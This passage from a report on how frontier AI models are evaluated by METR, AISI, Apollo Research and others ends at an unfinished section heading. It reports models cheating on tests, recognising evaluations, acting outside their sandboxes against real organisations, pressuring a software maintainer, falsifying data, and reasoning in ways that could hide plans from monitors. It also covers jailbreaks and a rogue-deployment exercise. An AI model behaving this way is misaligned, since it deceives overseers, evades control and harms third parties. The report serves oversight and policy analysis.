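| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of scoring cheating attempts has a drawback. Counting them all as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The remaining data could rule out so little that the upper limit was 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

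Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* noted that the lowest of the three figures would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest would put it far beyond both. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It also said that a test's prompts and the exact wording of its instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

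METR nevertheless reached a conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol, based on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR therefore did not believe that it could fully automate AI R&D, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks.

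This argument is reasonable, and METR was open about using it. But METR's main test contributed little to the conclusion, and some of the evidence used instead came from the company that made the model. Arguing from the trend would also work badly for a model that broke the trend, which is when an evaluation would be most valuable.

### Claude Opus 5.5: ten days and two questions

METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released the model. METR had API access over ten business days. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

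METR evaluated whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. It ran five demanding tasks. One was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another tested conceptual reasoning with a collection of arguments that people had rated.

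These tasks are closer to the feared outcome than most of the 2025 suite, since improving how a model trains is a real part of AI research. They answer the first question better than the second, because a test of a finished model is poor evidence about how fast its developer was working six months earlier. METR would need information from inside the company to judge that.

METR called the evaluation preliminary and said it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic was complying with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. It also did not try to determine whether the model had particular alignment properties.

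Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reached a more definite conclusion. It put the model's AI R&D abilities at or slightly above those of Claude Mythos 5.1, but far from substituting for Anthropic's researchers and engineers. Anthropic's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI, and it described the findings of external testing as consistent with this. A ten-day test could be consistent with quite different rates of progress inside the company, but a reader could easily think an outsider had confirmed Anthropic's judgement. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), said that METR and a second evaluator, Frontier Design, had tested the model before release.

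METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no later pre-deployment evaluation. The list contains 15 reports since March 2023, 12 of them done in partnership with developers and three on Chinese models that METR tested without the developers' involvement. METR's newest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November and covers models that were already public. In the second half of the title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

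### Limits of the method

The most immediate problem is a shortage of long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's current suite take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached the limit of what the suite could measure. When a model passes almost everything else, its time horizon depends on a handful of tasks, and cheating on two or three of them can completely change the result.

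Writing longer tasks is slow and expensive. A 100-hour task would occupy a skilled person for two and a half weeks, and METR would want several people to attempt it. One alternative is a task with an open-ended score, such as the NanoGPT competition, on which a stronger model can always do better. Another is MirrorCode, which METR developed with the research group Epoch AI. Agents must recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) reports that current agents can complete versions that would take people weeks. A computer can check the results, which is an advantage, but it also makes MirrorCode unlike research problems where nobody yet knows what a right answer looks like.

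Models can recognise that they are being tested, and a model that does so could hide an ability or behave better than it would in real use. Mowshowitz reports from Anthropic's system card that Claude Opus 4.6 can often tell a test from real use. METR observed substantial awareness of this kind in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the evaluation environment.

METR argued that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly. OpenAI had noticed the cheating and other incidents and told METR about them. This reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR also thought that catastrophic risk from current models was limited more by their capabilities than by their alignment.

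METR accepts that it might become more worried if a future model showed much less bad behaviour, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI has already reported incidents in which a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. On this view, neither good nor bad behaviour in a test would be very reassuring for long. METR concludes that evaluators cannot settle the question in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

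Short access periods make all of this harder. AISI's pilot approach begins with automated tests, which take one to two weeks including checks and a report. If the results are worrying, specialists spend another one to two weeks on manual tests. A serious finding leads to full red teaming and perhaps uplift studies, which can take several more weeks. Testing a model that needed every stage could take well over a month, while METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5.

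AISI tries to save time by reviewing and approving the planned experiments and a draft of the report before it receives a model. The draft leaves out only the results and the final elicitation settings. Approving the plan early also makes it harder to choose a convenient method after seeing the results. AISI could also do most of the testing on an earlier, similar model, but it has not settled how similar that model would need to be.

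METR has proposed periodic assessments of a whole company, which it thinks are a much more promising way to judge the risk of misalignment than testing one model at its release. These assessments would not depend on a launch date and would cover models that the developer is using internally.

### From a score to a verdict on risk

The last step, deciding what the results mean for risk, relies most on judgment. A time horizon, for example, is measured in hours and does not give the probability of a catastrophe. AISI wants to define in advance which results would cross a threshold for severe risk, but described this as a long-term ambition. It also considered the science too immature for outside evaluators to certify that a model is safe.

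Test tasks are tidier than real work. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) thinks the clear trend in METR's results suggests that it is measuring something real, but he notes that a computer can score every task in the suite. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, works best on tasks of this kind, so models may be better at the tests than at work that is harder to score.

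METR has found evidence of a gap between passing a test and producing usable work. In a randomised trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools were making them faster. METR then gave some of the same work to an AI agent and found that its code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a manual review. Later models may do much better than these early 2025 tools, but the gap remains relevant to any automatically scored evaluation.

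Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. If this holds more widely, test scores overstate what a model can do now but are still a fair guide to how fast models are improving. A decision about a particular release, though, depends on what that model can do now.

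The opposite error is also possible. In November 2026, after months of work with deep access to Anthropic, METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though Anthropic had redacted some of the key findings. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

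Only six weeks earlier, Anthropic had judged that its measures did not show a sustained doubling due to AI. The two assessments may be compatible, because if the total speed-up was about twofold and AI caused most but not all of it, AI's contribution could be slightly less than a doubling. The range is wide enough to allow either conclusion. But the longer investigation drew on Anthropic's unreleased models and internal records, and Mowshowitz reports that including the unreleased models raised the estimate. METR could not have learned this by running more tasks on Claude Opus 5.5.

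## How non-profits and national bodies have divided the work since 2023

METR spent months inside Anthropic studying one subject, how much AI was speeding up AI research. National bodies cover a wider range. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute listed four areas that it tested. The first was misuse, meaning how much models could help people with chemical and biological weapons or cyber attacks. The second was societal impacts, meaning how models affect people directly, for example by manipulating their beliefs. The third was autonomous systems, where it tested whether agents could carry out long series of actions in ways that might limit human oversight. The fourth was the safeguards that developers put around their models.

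METR's work for developers reflects its narrower focus on autonomy and loss of control. For example, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR tested whether the model could automate AI research. Anthropic reported that the results were consistent with its own conclusion that the model remained well below the level of its human engineers.

### Why governments keep some subjects

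Classified knowledge matters for choosing what to ask a model as well as for judging its answers. The AI Security Institute says that to choose questions, testers often need highly sensitive details about how someone could cause harm and who might try.

If people who try to build a certain weapon nearly always fail at the same stage, a model that can solve that stage is much more dangerous than one that can only explain the others. Testers need to know which stage it is to write the right question, and those who know may not be allowed to publish the question.

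This argument applies only to secret knowledge, not to whole subjects, and a lot of useful biology testing relies on knowledge that is hard to acquire but not classified. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, has a set of 322 questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments, written by specialists who have doctorates or are working towards them. The 36 virologists who tried them averaged 22.1%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%. SecureBio also gets access that the public does not. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

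Governments have also taken up work that non-profits do. In spring 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests for autonomous replication, which ARC Evals had tested for in GPT-4 two years earlier. AISI also has a team that attacks the systems developers use to monitor their own agents, as a METR employee did at Anthropic.

Some duplication between evaluators is useful, although AISI said in 2024 that it tried not to duplicate other people's work. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, less than a month after cheating had made it hard for METR to score GPT-5.6 Sol. The two organisations use different tasks, so the problem is unlikely to be specific to METR. Duplication is harder to justify when two groups with few staff build nearly the same test. SecureBio measures whether agents can reproduce biological AI tools from published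 papers, and in October 2026 AISI published a study of much the same question.

### Shared tools

Testers need to be able to run one another's tests to check one another's work. In early 2024 METR published its Task Standard, a common format for test tasks. Each task includes its instructions, the computer environment it needs and the code that scores the result, so another organisation can run it without rebuilding it.

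Inspect, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) released a few months later, covers more of the work. AISI says it handles prompts, long conversations, the scaffolding around an agent and marking by a second model. AISI added dozens of ready-made evaluations in November 2024 and has since released tools for isolating agents during a test and analysing their transcripts.

METR used to run its evaluations on its own software, Vivaria, but has moved to Inspect. Its current platform, Hawk, is built on Inspect and lets researchers run many evaluations at once on remote computers. In 2023 the UK government went to ARC Evals for expertise, and METR now does much of its testing with software that the government wrote. Inspect is open source, so using it gives AISI no control over METR's tests. But a fault in Inspect could affect both organisations' results, which might then agree only because they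 share the fault.

AISI has applied METR's time horizon measure to cyber tasks. It first estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and later revised this to every 4.7 months. The revision means the time horizon grows nearly sixfold in a year, rather than about 2.8-fold. In May 2026 AISI reported that recent models had exceeded its previous trends.

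AISI calls its set of cyber tasks narrow, and the doubling time also depends on how much computing each attempt may use, which evaluators normally cap. In a later post, AISI showed that raising the cap changed both the measured capability of agents and how fast the frontier appeared to move. A doubling time therefore describes models working under a particular cap, and an attacker might have more computing available.

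### The joint UK and US test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The British and American institutes published their first joint pre-deployment evaluation on 19 November 2024. They had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the model with others already available, so the work was more like two coordinated evaluations.

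The results were mixed. On 40 public cybersecurity challenges, US AISI recorded a success rate of 32.5% for the upgraded Sonnet and 35% for the best comparison model. It also tested how well models could improve small machine-learning systems, on a scale where 100% matched the best human improvement. Sonnet averaged 57% and the next best model 48%. On AISI's private software engineering tasks, Sonnet scored 66% and the next best model 64%. A gap of two percentage points on a limited set of tasks is weak evidence that one model is better.

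The safeguard tests were more conclusive. Both institutes could routinely get round the version of the safeguards they tested, using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Some of these jailbreaks were already public, so an attacker would not have needed a government's resources.

The institutes repeated the exercise with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. They continued to cooperate after the American presidency changed hands and both institutes changed their names. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it had weaker cyber capabilities than the leading closed American models.

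### A network attack in 32 steps

AISI builds realistic simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model could carry out a whole attack, because a single cybersecurity challenge does not show this. One range represents a company's network, and an agent has to complete 32 steps to take it over.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps of one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI reported that GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of these simulations.

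Such results can appear suddenly because a modest improvement at each step can turn a model that almost never completes an attack into one that usually does. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at each step 90% of the time would finish only about one attempt in 30. At 96% it would finish about three in ten, and at 99% nearly three-quarters. AISI did not make this calculation, and the numbers are only illustrative because real steps vary in difficulty and agents can retry them.

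Ten attempts is a small sample, so three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones because it had no defenders to detect and respond to the attack. The result shows that the model could sometimes carry out a long attack from start to finish without help, but not that it could do so against a well-defended company.

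### How the US government brings in outsiders

Besides CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers, the US government has tried two ways of using outside evaluators. In February 2024, NIST launched a consortium of more than 200 members to support US AISI. Members, including METR, universities, and AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, contribute expertise to guidelines and measurement methods. Membership mainly lets METR influence how testing is done, and does not entitle it to test anyone's model.

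The second arrangement was closer to delegation. In February 2025, US AISI reached an agreement with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers and also evaluates models. Scale would test models using methods it had developed with the institute. Testing was voluntary, and developers could choose whether to share the results with the government. A small national body could thus extend its methods to far more developers than its own staff could handle.

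Scale had the kind of commercial ties to the industry that METR avoids. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of the company, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. A developer might reasonably hesitate to give an unreleased model to a tester nearly half-owned by a competitor.

### The international network

The network of institutes that Hogarth had hoped for began work in San Francisco in November 2024. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. By February 2026 it had dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had, and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

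Its joint exercises are mainly about how to test. In July 2025, AISI published an account of an exercise on AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. Singapore's part covered nine languages and examined how well models could judge the behaviour of other agents. The participants were more interested in the problems they met while testing than in which model did best, since national bodies can't usefully compare results if they run the same test differently.

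The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice. Governments also make bilateral agreements. In May 2026 AISI agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, and in June the UK and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI safety and security.

None of this requires a developer's permission when the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are public. However, national bodies can usually study such models only after their public release. In July 2026 AISI reported that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

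### When agents under test acted on live systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each found that agents they were testing had acted against real organisations. METR reported in August that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the mid-July attack on Hugging Face. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

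AISI's own incident took place between 25 and 28 July, less than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. On the morning of 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within an hour.

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that only human vigilance had prevented harm in several cases.

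By these numbers, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or about a fifth, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. That agent also left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent.

The agents had not escaped, because AISI had given them internet access, partly so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. It wanted to measure what a capable attacker could get from the models. The public could not use the models in this form, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

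AISI's own mistakes contributed. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within its limits. AISI also had not told the agents to stay away from real people, because it had not thought models trained to behave well would need that instruction. But these mistakes don't explain everything, since some agents exceeded their limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

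AISI also admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider. It had some warning, because in April 2026 it had described an agent that, from inside an isolated test environment, worked out which organisation was running it and identified one of its human operators.

It remains unclear whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people, and AISI described the evidence as mixed. An agent that thinks it is in a fictional exercise may not intend to harm anyone, but its actions could still harm the maintainer it is dealing with.

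### What the testers changed

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation; previously, access was the default in this kind of test. It is adding finer controls on what agents can reach, and monitoring that can block an action during a test. Before a test begins, staff check that the agent can solve the task by the intended route. AISI also started searching past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, and arranged to work with METR on an independent review. That review would have a non-profit examine a government's testing, whereas the state usually oversees private bodies.

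By 1 October, AISI had made some of the security changes and said that work remained. Later that month, it published a separate study of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did.

OpenAI also put stricter controls on training and evaluations after the attack on Hugging Face, according to the company, and extended monitoring to all internal work in which Astra models used tools. Staff paused any work that did not meet the new rules. OpenAI adopted a version of one of its cyber benchmarks that keeps the agent offline throughout.

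These precautions may make a test understate the danger, because an agent without internet access can't do everything a real attacker could. A simulated internet partly avoids that problem, but a model may notice that it is fake.

### GPT-6 Astra and its outside testers

AISI met this difficulty when it tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. AISI built a new evaluation based on the recent incidents. It gave the agent a hard cyber task and internet access that appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything the agent could reach, so it could not affect real people.

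Astra often attacked targets outside its task. In one version of the task, where the instructions did not mention internet access, it did so in 60 of 499 runs. When AISI explicitly ruled out using the internet, the number fell to 2 of 500. On 28 September AISI added that Astra attacked such targets more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

Astra frequently considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. AISI began further experiments to test whether Astra attacked only when it had correctly identified its surroundings as simulated, because the results would then be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in the real world. AISI noted that in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted.

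OpenAI reports work by four outside testers on alignment, monitoring, biology and cyber capability:

| Tester | Kind of organisation | What it examined |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | National body | Unsanctioned actions, sabotage of AI safety research, and how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning |
| SecureBio | Non-profit | Biological knowledge, biology tasks for agents, and refusals |
| Apollo Research | Third-party evaluator | Strategic deception and sabotage |
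| Irregular | Security company | Offensive cyber capabilities |

A non-profit tested biology and a company tested cyber attacks, while the government body studied whether the model would misbehave and whether anyone would notice. This is almost the reverse of what the argument about classified knowledge would suggest. AISI has plenty of cyber expertise, so this was probably a choice about where it could add most in a short time. The arrangement changes from model to model. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI lists both CAISI and AISI as testers of cyber capabilities, and CAISI as a tester of biology capabilities too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists AISI under alignment, monitoring and safeguards, and Apollo Research under sandbagging. METR tested that model's capabilities in software and AI research.

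SecureBio received several versions of Astra, including one trained to help even with dangerous biology requests. Astra improved more in practical computer work than in general knowledge. It set a new record on SecureBio's virology test but did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens. On six tasks that involved rebuilding biological AI tools from papers, the helpful version reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

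Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In OpenAI's own tests, however, Astra compromised a hardened operating system and the official release of a browser, so Irregular's results alone would have been more reassuring. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework.

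Apollo Research had three days to test Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research did not treat this large apparent improvement as substantial evidence that Astra was well aligned. Astra's outputs mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do, and three days was too short to find out how much this affected its behaviour.

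AISI's work on monitoring produced some of the more worrying results. Monitors often depend on a model's written reasoning, so AISI measured how much Astra could do without writing any. On competition mathematics, its 50% time horizon without written reasoning was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also followed instructions about how to phrase its reasoning in 93% of samples, versus 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both abilities could help a model hide what it is doing.

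AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the mathematics problems in training, which would inflate the first result. AISI did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors, and it ran out of time to test monitoring on longer agent tasks, where a hidden plan would matter most.

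## Four views on who should test AI models

OpenAI had to agree to each outside tester of GPT-6 Astra, and no law decided who the testers would be. Some people want the state to take charge of testing. Others prefer independent groups that publish their findings, and others want a paid profession with accredited members. The Trump administration would rather leave the arrangements to the companies.

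These views overlap, partly because writing a test and running it are separate jobs. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the University of Oxford, lists four ways to get a test written: a government can write it, work with a contractor, fund a third party through a grant or leave it to an AI company. The UK government, for example, runs its own tests but paid FutureHouse for some of the biology ones.

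### The state should test, with outside help

The UK's Frontier AI Taskforce argued in 2023 that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". A developer with a product to sell has a reason not to look too hard for dangers in it.

That argument supports outside testing, but a non-profit could also do it. The case for government testing in particular rests on security knowledge and accountability. The taskforce's advisory board included the director of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. Voters also had a kind of control over the taskforce that they lack over a private evaluator, because ministers answered to Parliament for it and its spending came under the usual Treasury controls.

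A government can also force a company to cooperate if the legislature gives it the power. After the attack on Hugging Face, two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that no US agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They proposed a federal body that could compel documents and testimony, and work with groups such as METR.

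Critics doubt that governments are competent to test AI models. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in May 2023 that nobody in government could get it right. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue more cautiously that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts and to adapt to new models. AISI's success in recruiting technical staff is good evidence against Schmidt's claim, and Brundage and colleagues credit AISI and CAISI with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. But AISI may be an exception, and even CAISI has a much smaller budget.

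A competent agency could still have too much power. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a classified process for assessing models' cyber capabilities. Participating developers are asked to give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before selected partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider with the relevant expertise can catch the agency's errors.

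The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The added assessors would probably catch technical mistakes, but they would be less useful against political pressure, because the centres already work under contract to the Department of Defense.

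### Independent evaluators should publish what they find

METR, the best-known evaluator outside industry and government, bases its case for openness on who bears the risk. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), it compared AI testing with crash tests for cars and clinical trials of medical devices. Those tests happen before sale because the main danger is to the customer, but a powerful AI model can harm people who have never used it, even before the company releases it.

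METR described three ways this could happen. Thieves could steal the model's weights. Employees could misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. Or the model could pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research, copying its weights out of the company or winning human supporters through persuasion or coercion. A test shortly before release comes too late for any of these. Training is also hard to undo. A company can withdraw a model from the public or tell its staff to stop using it, but as long as the weights exist, someone can steal them.

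METR therefore wanted companies to test models for dangerous capabilities before their staff use them widely, and to forecast a model's capabilities before training it. It also asked for stronger security, published policies on how companies decide to build more capable models, and much better protection for whistleblowers.

METR still thought pre-deployment testing was probably necessary. But it objected to relying on "closed-door" tests by a few organisations, because people exposed to a risk should know what the company is doing about it, and independent experts should scrutinise those measures. Openness is also useful because people who know that an unreleased model can produce a convincing photograph of anything can be suspicious of the images they see.

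The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 strengthens METR's argument, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during an internal test. Checking what customers could do with the model would not have prevented it.

Apollo Research argues that even thorough testing of the finished model is not enough to assess scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. Signs of scheming could appear partway through training and disappear before it ends. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to test checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and to review the training data and the developer's response to warning signs.

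MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports an experiment in which Apollo Research fine-tuned checkpoints from an OpenAI training run. In one scenario, a late checkpoint sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. This is evidence that behaviour can change a lot during training, but not that worrying behaviour disappears before the final version.

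### METR's changing role

In 2024 METR described its work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations, correcting people who thought it had audited the models. Non-disclosure agreements covered all the work, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. Nobody formally expected the findings to affect a release. METR also thought its access had been too limited for a proper evaluation.

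METR prioritized the science of evaluation, which it could pursue without being an auditor. Whether it would do more testing itself depended partly on whether governments required companies to give access to their models, and whether governments preferred to test them themselves.

METR's work now looks more like auditing. Since October 2025 it has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, publishing the two latest reviews in October and November 2026. For the earliest review, METR read unredacted material, so it could say publicly whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first real audits in the field, though at their lowest level of assurance.

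METR has also moved towards the kind of testing it called for in January 2025. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read non-public evidence for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR needed the companies' approval to publish any of that evidence, but they had no editorial control. The work included the three-week exercise at Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, the tester had to imagine being an evil Claude and work out how to launch a rogue deployment inside the company.

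All of this still depends on companies' goodwill. Brundage and colleagues warn that an evaluator may soften its criticism of a developer to keep access to its next model. Companies can also limit what outsiders investigate. Outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, but according to MINT Lab the agreed scope left out how the agents' behaviour had arisen during training. That is what Apollo Research most wants outsiders to examine.

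METR refuses payment, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs access. It has called for formal arrangements that commit companies to giving evaluators access, and said it did not yet have any such arrangements.

### Testing should become a paid profession

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes the opposite position on payment. Apollo generally asks to be paid fair market value, but never asks for a fee that depends on the result. It argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and that the field should model itself on larger, well-established industries.

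The field's small size supports this argument. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. Donors may not want to pay for many more, but income from fees would grow with the amount of testing.

The most detailed plan for such a profession comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. Fortune (2026) summed up its founding idea as a ban on AI companies grading their own homework. The taskforce used almost the same phrase, but Brundage wants private auditors to do most of the evaluation, under public supervision. He thinks this would draw on more expertise than governments can hire and would stop any one institution from controlling oversight.

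An AVERI-style audit would examine a whole company. Brundage and colleagues point out that a test of one model can be accurate and still mislead, because the company may be using a more dangerous model internally or ignoring its own release rules. They propose four levels of assurance, with very rough costs:

| Level | How auditors would work | What they might be able to conclude | Estimated cost |
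|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks, relying heavily on the company's statements | Testing found no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyber attacks | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Several months, relying mainly on direct evidence | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Continuous access over several years | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year |
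| 4. Very high | Continuous access, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the third very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible. They think the fourth might one day be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

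The profession would also need its own rules. According to METR (2025), its staff helped write AEF-1, an early standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with specialities such as biosecurity, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could inspect audits and revoke an auditor's credentials. Government would approve the non-profit's standards, but the non-profit could pay more than government salaries.

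AVERI has tried one way to protect both sides' secrets. In August 2026 it reported a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure part of a computer, where Google could not see the questions and AVERI could not see the model's weights. According to MINT Lab, AVERI took no payment and gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a score. The method is promising but incomplete, because AVERI could not inspect all of the code and Google's own services helped verify that the secure system worked as claimed.

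### How far the comparison with financial audit holds

Accountants examine confidential records and publish conclusions that investors rely on without seeing the records. AI companies likewise have secrets that outsiders need someone to check.

Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to prevent accounting scandals, as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. After Enron, the United States created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. AVERI's "auditor of auditors" is modeled on that board. Conflicts of interest have persisted despite this oversight, and the public still tends to think that an audit guarantees there is no fraud.

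Auditors' dependence on a few clients would probably be a worse problem in AI than in other professions. Those professions often treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An auditor that worked equally for six AI companies and no one else would get about 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher for AI, or that auditors could also take other work.

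Accounting also has detailed rules that apply to many companies, but frontier AI has no accepted equivalent. AI auditors would therefore often have to use a company's own safety policy, and a company could pass by writing a weak one. Financial accounts describe a past period, whereas a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change.

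Financial audit is therefore a useful guide to handling secrets and supervising auditors, but it is poor evidence that AI audits would find the dangers that matter.

One objection to a paid profession is that auditors will please whoever pays them. Brundage and colleagues list alternatives, including payment by insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator, but do not recommend one because there is little evidence of how well they work. Brundage has also suggested that "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Lab. A company could then not reward a lenient auditor with more work.

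Insurers have a financial interest in accurate results. But according to an article in Fortune (2026), they currently have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks. They need good audits before they can price the risk, so they are unlikely to pay for the first ones.

In its argument about training, as MINT Lab reports it, Apollo Research says that developers' own engineers best understand the failures they already want to fix, and that outsiders are needed for the cases developers have least reason to examine. This suggests another problem with a voluntary market, since few companies would buy the most useful audits unless a law required them. An Illinois law will require them from 2028.

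### Companies should organise the checking themselves

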